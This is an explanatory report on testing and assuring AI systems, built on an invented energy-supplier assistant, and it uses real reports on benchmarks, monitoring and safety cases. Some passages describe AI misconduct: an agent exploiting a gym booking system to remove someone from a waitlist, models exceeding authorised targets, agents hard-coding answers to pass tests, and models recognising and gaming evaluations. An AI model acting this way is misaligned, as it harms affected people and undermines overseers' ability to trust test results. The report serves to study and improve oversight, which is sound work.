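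*Medical Report Summarisation* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) reports that the recommendation was sometimes right even when the application had got a fact wrong. SoftServe thinks this probably happened because several facts can each lead to the same recommendation. Misreading a polyp's size might not affect the follow-up date for a patient with many polyps, but could determine it for a patient with one. Testing only the recommendations would have missed these errors. The program's code also did not cover some unusual cases.

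The energy supplier's assistant could make a similar mistake if it read the wrong month's bill but still correctly refused a credit. To catch this, the evaluator has to check which bill the assistant fetched.

Checking intermediate steps is even more important when a system takes actions. IMDA's October 2026 guide to testing AI agents recommends examining what an agent does throughout a task, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). IMDA's chief executive gave the example of an agent that exploited a weakness in a gym's booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. An evaluator who checked only whether the agent had made the booking might have passed the agent. Likewise, the energy supplier's assistant could write "I've credited £30" after issuing the credit twice, so the evaluator needs the credit tool's log as well as the reply.

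### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Suppose the supplier's judge reads 5,000 test answers and flags 200 of them, or 4%. The true error rate is probably not 4%, because the judge misses some wrong answers and flags some right ones. Let *q* be the share of answers it flags, *p* the true share that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong answers it catches and *c* the share of right answers it clears. Its flags are the wrong answers it catches plus the right answers it fails to clear:

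*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

With *s* at 80% and *c* at 97%, the estimated error rate is (0.04 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or about 1.3%. That means about 65 of the 5,000 answers were wrong. The judge flagged 52 of these and missed 13, and its other 148 flags were false alarms. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

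The estimate is very sensitive to the share of right answers that the judge clears:

| Right answers cleared | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 96% | 0% |
| 97% | 1.3% |
| 98% | 2.6% |

If experts had measured the 97% on a sample of 1,000 right answers, chance could have moved it by about one percentage point either way. The supplier's error rate could then be anywhere from roughly zero to 2.6%. The share of wrong answers caught affects the estimate much less here. The estimate would be 1.5% if that share were 70%, and 1.1% if it were 90%.

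The supplier can improve this estimate with little effort by having an expert read the 200 flagged answers. The expert would find about 52 that were wrong, and dividing 52 by 80% gives 65 again, without using the 97%. The supplier still has to know what share of wrong answers the judge misses, which it can estimate by giving the judge answers that experts know to be wrong. Staff can easily make such answers by changing digits in correct ones, but a collection of real mistakes is better because real mistakes may be harder to spot.

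Testers often report how often a judge agrees with experts, but this rate is a poor measure of the judge when wrong answers are rare. The supplier's judge would agree with a perfect expert on 96.8% of answers, while a program that passed every answer would agree on 98.7% without catching any wrong ones. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is 0.38 for the judge and 0 for the program.

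The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the supplier switches to a new model that makes just as many mistakes but words them more convincingly, so the judge catches 60% of them instead of 80%. If the supplier kept using the old figure, its estimated error rate would fall from 1.3% to 1.0%, and it would report an improvement that had not happened. The supplier therefore has to measure the judge's error rates again whenever it changes the assistant or the judge.

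## What a passed evaluation says about a system in use

Suppose the energy supplier runs 3,000 test conversations and its evaluators find nothing unacceptable. That result falls well short of showing that the assistant doesn't make mistakes, though someone in the company will probably soon make that claim to customers. Each step from the result to the claim requires an assumption that the result doesn't support.

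### Four claims that people run together

| Claim | At the energy supplier | Extra premise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No failure was seen | Evaluators found nothing unacceptable in 3,000 conversations | An honest record |
| The system passed this test | On conversations like these, failures are rarer than the supplier's limit | The scoring catches real failures, and there are enough independent cases |
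| It will behave this way in use | Customers will see failures no more often than the testers did | Test cases resemble real ones, the model treats both alike, and nothing relevant has changed |
| It cannot fail | No conversation can ever produce an unacceptable output | An argument that covers every possible conversation |

The £50 limit on credits comes closest to "cannot fail" because it is a fixed rule. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for the sentences a language model writes, and more testing will not produce one.

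OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model launched in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The previous model, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and the new one in 0%. A drop that large is good evidence of improvement but much weaker evidence that the true rate is zero, since 100 cases without a failure would still be compatible with a rate of 3%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

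### Why 3,000 clean tests allow 200 failures a month

Suppose each test conversation has the same probability *p* of failing, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

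*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the energy supplier's 200,000 conversations a month, it gives:

| Tests, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |

The figure of 200 failures a month is an upper limit, not a forecast. If the true failure rate were above 1 in 1,000, the system would pass 3,000 tests without a failure less than 5% of the time, so the supplier can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. The same result is consistent with 150 failures a month or with none.

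Medicine has the same problem with rare complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule at a time when some were claiming series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication. They took it from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley, with the title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

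Most deployers cannot do the checking that the last row of the table requires. At three minutes each, checking 300,000 conversations would take 15,000 hours, or more than eight years of one person's work. A language-model judge would be quicker, but with the 3% false alarm rate assumed earlier, it would wrongly flag about 9,000 conversations. For a failure as serious as disclosing a customer's data, where even two a month is too many, the supplier therefore needs both test results and evidence about how the software restricts access.

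Several common practices make the bound too optimistic:

- Testers may reword the same questions. If the 3,000 tests are 100 questions in 30 wordings each, and the assistant gets every wording of a question right or every one wrong, the supplier really has 100 tests. The bound is then 3%, or 6,000 failures a month.
- The evaluator may overlook failures. If it misses a fifth of them, the ceiling rises from 200 a month to 250.
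- The supplier may report only its best run. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 3,000 comes back clean about 5% of the time, but the chance of at least one clean batch in ten is 40%.

A single failure in the 3,000 cases raises the 95% upper bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, or 316 failures a month instead of 200. To get back to 200, the supplier has to test the repaired system on fresh cases. It cannot just fix that one answer and count the original test as clean.

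### A small sample with some failures

When a test does find failures, the true failure rate may be higher or lower than the measured rate. For example, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode missed 9 of 52 real overeager actions (17%). The plausible range for its true miss rate includes every rate at which 9 misses out of 52 would be unsurprising.

Nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. If the true rate were 30%, the expected number of misses would be 15.6, with a standard deviation of √(52 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 3.3, so nine is two standard deviations below the expected number. At 9%, the expected number would be 4.7, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so nine is about two standard deviations above it. Results more than two standard deviations from the expected number happen only about 5% of the time.

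A pass mark can hide this range. If a deployer accepted any classifier that missed at most 20% of the 52 actions, a classifier with a true miss rate of 25% would still pass about one time in five.

### Whether test cases resemble real ones

The supplier's bound applies only to conversations like those in the test. Suppose one real conversation in ten is messy, with half a pasted bill and two questions at once, and the assistant fails on 2% of these and on none of the others. It would fail 400 customers a month but pass a test of 3,000 tidy questions without a single failure. A test of the same size that matched real use would include 300 messy conversations, and the chance of seeing no failures would be about 0.2%.

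Tests can also be harder than real use. OpenAI built one set of safety tests around conversations its existing models did not yet handle well, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra states that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. OpenAI also ran these tests without the filters and other safeguards its products use. A deployer therefore cannot estimate how many errors its own system will make by multiplying these rates by its number of conversations.

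### Whether the test measures what it names

SWE-bench Verified has been one of the most widely used tests of AI programming. Each of its 500 problems comes from an issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue description and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check the model's change. OpenAI introduced this version in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each one, and removed the faulty ones they found.

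Most deployers could not take that much care, and it still did not keep faulty problems out of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Even if the other 362 problems in the benchmark were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

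In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description did not mention, so a working fix with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description omitted.

The benchmark also makes the opposite error, passing changes that maintainers would reject. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed changes that had passed the tests and would have turned many of them down. That is a small group of reviewers, and their projects account for only 95 of the 500 problems. Still, a maintainer's decision is closer to what an employer wants to know than a passed test is.

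The range of tasks is narrow too. In a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain describe the benchmark as one of the best public tests of coding agents but note that it focuses on simple bug fixes in familiar projects. The human-written solutions that METR sampled changed about 17 lines of code on average. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can build a large new feature.

The energy supplier could make each of these mistakes on a smaller scale. A program that looks for "27.4p" would fail a correct answer of "27.40 pence". It would also pass a reply that gives 27.4p as the price of gas when that is the price of electricity. Reading 50 passes and 50 failures would take an afternoon and probably reveal either problem.

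### Whether the model had seen the answers

SWE-bench problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in models' training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, the software version that introduced it.

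OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for hints. The result shows that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but not how many points this added to any model's score.

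A model can also find answers during the test. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes each project's later history, which contains the human solution.

The supplier's own tariff questions are less likely to appear in a model's training data, but its staff can still leak them to the assistant. If engineers reword the system prompt until the assistant gets the same 500 questions right, the score will rise even if answers to other questions don't improve. Someone might also save the answer sheet in the folder the assistant searches. The supplier can guard against both by keeping some questions away from the engineers and comparing the scores on the two sets. A score of 99% on the familiar questions and 93% on the unseen ones would suggest that the engineers had fitted the prompt to the test.

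### Whether the same input gives the same output

A language model can answer the same question correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason testing before release is not enough.

The rule of three still holds despite this variation, because each test is one draw from the range of possible answers, as is each real conversation. But a single attempt can mislead testers about a particular question. Suppose the assistant gets the exit fee wrong one time in five. An engineer who edits the prompt and tries the question once has an 80% chance of seeing a correct answer even if the edit did nothing. The engineer would need 14 correct answers in a row to bring the chance of such a false success below 5%.

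An attacker can also keep trying, so in one of its attack tests OpenAI counts a defence as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts.

### Whether the model behaves differently in a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of this awareness.

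A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI measures both from the model's written reasoning, so it would not count a model that recognised a test without writing this down.

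Recognising tests could weaken a clean result slightly or make it worthless. Suppose a model recognised 41.1% of the supplier's 3,000 tests and behaved perfectly in those, but behaved in the others as it would with customers. Only the other 1,767 tests would be informative, and the ceiling would rise from 200 failures a month to about 340. If the model silently recognised every test and behaved well only for that reason, 3,000 clean results would be no evidence of how it behaves with customers.

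The risk is probably lower for billing questions than for the elaborate scenarios that developers use to elicit misconduct from a model, because a question about a unit rate looks much the same in a test as in real use. The supplier can reduce the risk further by testing with past conversations, after replacing the personal details.

### Whether the system has changed

A test result applies only to the configuration tested. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested several variants of the model before release. An early variant with the system-level filters switched off rarely refused the requests in one test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester who saw only those would not have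 noticed the weakness in the underlying model.

Smaller changes can also affect results. When Epoch AI upgraded the software and token limits it uses to run SWE-bench Verified, scores rose significantly for the models it retested. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on a set of health evaluations 19 days after publishing them because it had configured the tests wrongly. OpenAI also warns in the model's system card that scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

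The supplier should record the exact model version, system prompt, documents, tools and filter thresholds with every evaluation result. If it changes any of these, it has to decide whether the old result still applies. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt probably doesn't require 3,000 new tests, but changing the model does.

A result can also go out of date through what engineers call drift, where the software stays the same but the customers or their questions change. Customers ask different questions in a cold January than in June, and a rise in energy prices could bring in thousands who have never struggled with a bill before.

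### What monitoring adds

Monitoring deals with several of these problems directly, because it measures real conversations with the system as it is now. Rao and colleagues define it broadly as any type of measurement after a system has gone into at least partial use. They started with 23 papers, held three workshops in April and May 2025, and followed up citations and participants' suggestions until they had 87 papers. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies took part. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments into six categories, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. The examples here are invented:

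| Category | What it covers | At the energy supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of sampled tariff answers that match the documents |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Response times and failed calls to the billing database |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often customers repeat a question or ask for a person |
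| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Attempts to open someone else's account |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and rules | Whether transfers of customers in hardship meet the regulator's rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether households in debt get help sooner or later than before |

The report is a survey of difficulties. It shows what practitioners find hard, but it does not measure how many failures monitoring catches.

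Many of the difficulties would affect a company like the energy supplier. Participants found no trusted standards to monitor against, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Logs can contain private information, so the people best placed to spot a fault may not be allowed to read them. A deployer may not be able to inspect a provider's model, and the provider may not know how the deployer uses it. Providers release new versions quickly, while qualified reviewers are scarce and expensive. Companies have little incentive to publish incidents that could embarrass them or lead to a lawsuit.

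Customer feedback is cheap to collect but unreliable. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. A customer the assistant undercharged has no reason to complain, and one who trusted a wrong exit fee may never discover the error.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Rao and colleagues report that the correct answers needed to check a system's outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable in real use, which makes it hard to measure whether the system is getting worse.

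The supplier can have staff check a random sample of conversations. Checking 1,000 a month would take 50 hours at three minutes each. If the sample contained no failures, the rule of three would still allow up to 600 failures among the month's 200,000 conversations. Six months of samples without a failure would lower that limit to 100 a month, but only if neither the assistant nor its customers had changed, so a supplier that replaces its model every two months could never combine six months of results this way.

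Random sampling is a particularly poor way to check that anyone who says they cannot pay reaches a person. If 1,000 customers a month say this and the classifier misses 100 of them, reviewers will on average find one missed customer in every 2,000 randomly sampled conversations. They would do better to search the conversations that mention payment but that the classifier did not transfer. Missed payments can also point to these customers, but they come months later and do not show what the customer told the assistant.

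Automatic drift alarms compare this month's conversations with last month's, so they do not need a set of correct answers. They can show the supplier that customers are suddenly asking about exit fees, but not whether the assistant's replies are correct. They also would not go off if someone had labelled last year's tariff as current, because customers would ask the same questions as before. The supplier would find that error only by checking the file against the prices it had agreed with its customers.

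## What an assurance framework is and how an assurance case is built

Suppose a regulator asks the energy supplier how it knows that one customer's data never reaches another customer. The supplier can send its access settings, test reports and staff rules, but it also has to explain why this evidence supports the claim, clearly enough for the regulator to find any weak point.

### Assurance, testing, compliance and guarantees

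Assurance means giving others justified confidence in a specific claim. ISO/IEC/IEEE note that assurance is by definition about a claim, so a company that calls its AI "assured" without naming one has told its customers very little. A customer who trusts an AI assistant because it is polite has confidence without justification. Even if an assistant never discloses anything it shouldn't, its supplier can't offer assurance of this until someone has gathered the evidence.

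Assurance is easy to confuse with three other things:

| | At the energy supplier | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Testers held 3,000 conversations and saw no disclosure | Whether these were the right conversations |
| Compliance | Staff completed the privacy assessment that company policy requires | Whether the assistant discloses data |
| Guarantee | The supplier promises £100 to anyone whose data it discloses | Whether a disclosure is likely |
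| Assurance | The supplier explains why its settings, tests and staff checks support its claim about disclosures | Whether every step of the explanation is true |

A company can offer a guarantee with no evidence at all, if it can afford the payouts.

A shared standard saves each reader from working out what a supplier meant by "tested". The UK government goes further, arguing that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". That seems too strong, because a clear argument could persuade a regulator without citing any standard.

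### Three designs and what they examine

An assurance framework specifies in advance which claims the deployer will make, what evidence each claim needs, who decides whether the evidence is good enough, and what would reopen the decision. If the supplier set its limit at two disclosures only after testers had found two in 3,000 conversations, it would be fitting the limit to the result.

Three common designs handle these choices differently:

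| | Management-system standard | Government assessment | Assurance case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines | An organisation's processes | A planned use of AI | One claim about one system |
| Typical evidence | Policies, records, internal audits | Risk ratings, plans, test results if there are any | Whatever supports each step of the argument |
| Who decides | An auditor | Officials in the agency | Whoever has to rely on the claim or answer for it |
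| What reopens the decision | The next scheduled audit | A material change in the use | Any sign that a step is false |

ISO/IEC 42001, the main management-system standard for AI, covers the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. The UK government classes it as a standard for process, management and governance, separate from standards for product performance. In its example of a bias audit, the government uses ISO/IEC 42001 to help establish what processes an organisation has for responsible innovation. It lists other standards for judging whether the measured bias is low enough to deploy the system.

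Australian government officials use the AI impact assessment tool to assess a planned use of AI. Twenty-one agencies tried an early draft in late 2024, when it was called the "Pilot AI assurance framework". The Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI impact assessment tool* says the agency changed the title to better reflect the tool's scope and purpose. The new name seems more accurate, because officials can fill in much of the form before there is a system to test.

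Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), an officer rates eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and loss of privacy, by likelihood and consequence. The highest rating becomes the overall rating. When people disagree about a rating, the officer uses the higher one. If every risk is low, a second officer can approve the AI use at that point. Otherwise the agency must complete a full assessment, narrow the use until every risk is low, or drop it. A high rating also requires review by a governance body.

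The tool would cover the energy supplier's assistant if an Australian agency ran it, because the public would talk to it directly and it uses personal data. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing such uses and must revalidate an assessment after any material change in scope, usage or operation.

The guidance suggests acceptance criteria that are "specific, objective and verifiable". Criteria that meet this standard are close to the claims of an assurance case. But an agency that has not yet tested its system can complete the form by describing its testing plans. The Digital Transformation Agency also warns staff not to treat the tool as authorising a use of AI.

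*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the UK framework that CDDO announced in September 2025, gives testing a larger role. Senior owners and governance boards use test evidence to decide whether to go ahead, and teams test again when the data or the model changes. Departments can adapt the framework to their own needs, which is sensible for such varied work, but two departments could both follow it and accept very different error rates.

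Assurance cases come from safety engineering, where a case about safety is called a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The energy supplier would therefore need one case for the customer assistant and another for the same model when it drafts answers for call-centre staff.

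### How a certified company can have a failing system

Suppose the energy supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It has an AI policy, a named owner, a risk register and a yearly internal audit. In March an engineer gives the assistant access to linked accounts so that landlords can ask about several properties at once. The engineer files a change request, a colleague completes a risk assessment and the owner signs it. Nobody realises that the billing system also links the accounts of couples who have separated. A man asks about "my other account", and the assistant gives him his former wife's new address.

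An auditor who checked the process would find the request, the risk assessment and the signature in order, but this conversation is enough to reject the claim that no customer's data reaches another customer.

The certificate still has some value, because a supplier with a working management system is more likely to have someone who receives the woman's complaint, traces the cause and corrects the permission. Repeated disclosures should also eventually count against the supplier at an audit. But the certificate mainly shows how the supplier handles problems rather than how often its assistant causes them. A small firm without a certificate could have a good assurance case today that no longer holds next month, because nobody there has the job of noticing changes.

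### A small assurance case for customer data

ISO/IEC/IEEE build assurance cases from context, claims, evidence and inferences, which are the steps of reasoning that connect them. This invented case describes the assistant before the engineer linked the accounts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | From January to June, no reply from the assistant contains another customer's personal data |
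| Context | Version 4 of the assistant, in chats with logged-in customers. The supplier has not trained the model on customer records. The case excludes stolen passwords and details that customers type in themselves |
| Inference | The assistant can disclose only data that it receives, either from the account it opens or from the supplier's other material |
| Sub-claim 1 | The assistant can open only the account that matches the login |
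| Evidence: permission limit | Each chat gets a temporary credential for one account. Engineers used these credentials to request 500 other accounts, and the database refused every request |
| Sub-claim 2 | Nothing else the assistant receives contains customer data |
| Evidence: test result | Testers put invented customers' details into other accounts and chats, then held 3,000 conversations. None of the details appeared in a reply |
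| Sub-claim 3 | Each account contains only its own customer's data |
| Evidence: staff procedure | A second employee checks every transfer or merger of accounts |

If the inference and the three sub-claims are true, the top claim must also be true. ISO/IEC/IEEE call such an argument valid. It is sound only if the premises are actually true, and an assurance case has to be both valid and sound.

The permission limit matters most here. Three thousand clean tests alone would still be consistent with up to 200 disclosures a month, so the test is mainly useful for finding routes the engineers overlooked. Under the strict definition of a claim, the supplier should also state its uncertainty. It might put its confidence at 95%, but that would be a judgment, because no agreed formula combines a permission setting, a test and an employee's diligence into one percentage.

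One doubt that would defeat the case is that an account may contain a previous tenant's bills. When a tenant moves out, staff sometimes put the new tenant's name on the old account instead of opening a new one. If the new tenant asks why the January bill was so high, the assistant explains the previous tenant's bill, even though the credential has worked as designed. The test could not reveal the problem because each invented account had only ever had one owner. The second employee approved the transfer because the new name and address were correct. Sub-claim 3 is therefore false, so the argument is valid but unsound.

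The supplier can investigate this by searching for accounts that contain bills from before the current customer's start date. If it finds any, it can restrict the credential to bills issued since that date, which replaces a staff check with a technical guardrail. If it cannot do this before January, it should delay the launch or narrow the claim. Spending an afternoon looking for doubts like this one is probably more useful than running another 3,000 tests.

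Suppose the head of customer service decides whether to accept the case. The supplier's framework requires her to reopen it at the end of June, or sooner if the supplier changes the model, widens the assistant's access or hears of a disclosure. Under that rule, she would have had to re-examine sub-claim 1 after the engineer's change in March, before any customer used the new feature.

An assurance case can have all the right parts and still be weak. The 2011 edition of the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard for assurance cases set minimum requirements for their structure but not for the quality of their contents.

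### From measured safeguards to an estimate of risk

The supplier's case concerns accidental disclosure. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has worked on similar arguments about deliberate misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom.
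2. Describe the planned safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either producing or assessing some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The fifth step is difficult without a way to decide how strong a safeguard needs to be. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces one possible answer, a safety case for an imaginary developer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full argument. Its top claim is that the AI assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount, *T*, of expected large-scale harm.

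To measure the safeguards, the developer first pays skilled testers to try to get past them and records how long each tester needs to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the delay that a ban would have caused. A separate test measures that delay.

The developer then estimates the risk per year:

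*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts to cause the harm, *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist before giving up. The integral is the average chance of success. Uplift, the harm the assistant adds, is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

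Safeguards reduce risk in this model by using up people's time. If *w* is the time that some piece of work would take with an unprotected assistant and *E* is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards, then

*p*(with safeguards, *w* + *E*) = *p*(without safeguards, *w*)

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year. Half are by people who give up after 9 weeks and half by people who give up after 27. The safeguards add two weeks to every week of useful work, so 9 weeks achieve what 3 would without them, and 27 achieve what 9 would. These figures are invented:

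| | Chance of success, 9 weeks | Chance of success, 27 weeks | Successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3 | |
| Assistant, no safeguards | 1% | 4% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Safeguards weakened to one extra week per week | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If the developer has set *T* at the harm from 0.5 added successes a year, it can release the assistant with full safeguards. If the safeguards weakened as in the last row, the harm would exceed *T*.

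The developer follows three policies based on the risk estimate. It does not release an assistant whose estimated risk is above *T*. It keeps testing the safeguards after release. If the estimate is heading above *T*, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they simulated the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working altogether. With their example figures, the risk took three months to rise above *T*, because each attempt to cause harm takes a long time. The method would not work for harm that someone could cause in a few days.

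Much of the argument depends on numbers that nobody can measure directly. If the experts in the invented example expected 200 attempts a year instead of 100, the assistant would add 0.6 successes and fail, even with the same safeguards. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". By a count of their published case, seven of the entries listed as evidence rely wholly or partly on expert judgment.

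The case also assumes that the testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for, that the test requests are representative, and that safeguards do not change which requests people make or in what order. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of the model's assumptions are false but argue that developers can choose cautious versions of them. But a developer that is too cautious and keeps overestimating the risk will restrict harmless uses.

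Another premise is that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues defended this partly by arguing that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Recent models often recognise when they are being tested, so a developer writing this case today would need newer evidence.

The calculation is useful even with such uncertain inputs because it shows which guesses the decision depends on. A reader who expects 200 attempts can redo the calculation with that number, but could not do so if the developer only described its safeguards as "robust".

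### How companies establish trust in practice

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in industries from banking to defence, for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). The practitioners largely agreed that a trustworthy system consistently does what it should and nothing else. They had four ways of establishing trust in a system, and many organisations combined several.

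| Approach | How it works | Example from the interviews | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Measure results in use | A company that plans airline crews' schedules tracks the outcomes | Feedback may be slow or missing |
| Engineering | Staged tests, approval gates and risk analysis | A consultant splits a one-button underwater mission into about 250 parts | Methods for AI are still under development |
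| Statistical | Accept errors within limits and watch for drift | A defence architect lets the wording vary if the facts are right | Customers struggle to define the limits |
| Containment | Treat the model as untrusted and restrict it | A government platform never shows the model raw personal data | Extra infrastructure is expensive |

The energy supplier's case relies mostly on containment, because its strongest evidence is a limit on what the assistant can read.

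Ordinary software companies gave AI a lot of freedom to write code and documents, but usually little freedom in the finished product. Most had no outside regulator, so they set their own rules. They typically relied on staff reviews at set points or on formal test gates, and hoped to move to continuous automated checks. Several practitioners said AI was producing work faster than people could review it. One described generative AI as "a genius junior engineer". Another checked whether AI agents were hard-coding expected answers to pass tests.

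In safety-critical industries, regulators and standards bodies set many of the rules. Companies in these industries deliberately limited what AI could do, and assurance was often the main obstacle to letting it do more. A software architect who works on driver assistance was aiming for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure. He said the industry lacks the tools to write assurance cases for such systems: "We don't have trustworthiness at all". He proposes deciding now what evidence to collect over the next four or five software releases.

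*What is AI assurance*, from BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, is more positive and describes connected and autonomous vehicles as a sector with advanced practice. Both views could be right, because carmakers may be better at assurance than most industries and still be far from what they need for generative AI.

The interviews cannot show which approach prevents the most failures. Bosch and colleagues recruited many participants through professional networks, spoke mostly to technical staff at large organisations, and did not always separate AI that helps write software from AI inside a product. They propose that trustworthiness depends on matching the AI's authority to the organisation's ability to check, contain and supervise it, but they have not yet tested this.

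In one reported incident, engineers gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. In the next test, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its emergency cut-off had to stop it.

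## How assurance frameworks are themselves verified

Suppose the underwater vehicle's owners require engineers to repeat the controlled tests whenever they give it more autonomy. An auditor can quickly check whether the engineers comply. Checking whether the tests would reveal a dangerous fault takes more work, and finding out whether companies with such a rule lose fewer vehicles takes far more.

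### Three questions about a framework

The same questions apply to any assurance framework:

| Question | What would answer it | At the energy supplier | How often anyone answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people follow the framework? | Records, interviews and spot checks | The owner signed every release and reopened the case after every change | Often |
| Is the evidence sound? | Repeating some tests and looking for gaps between the results and the claim | An outsider searches for accounts that contain a previous tenant's bills | Sometimes |
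| Does following the framework make systems safer? | Comparing failures in similar systems with and without it | The supplier discloses less customer data than it would have done otherwise | Very rarely |

Nobody can check whether a company followed a framework that is too vague to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 AI developers' published policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, so a company could briefly consider a pause, continue development and still comply.

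The vagueness is avoidable, since a company that adopted the best practice from each existing policy would score 54%. It also has legal consequences, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Their scores cover only written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

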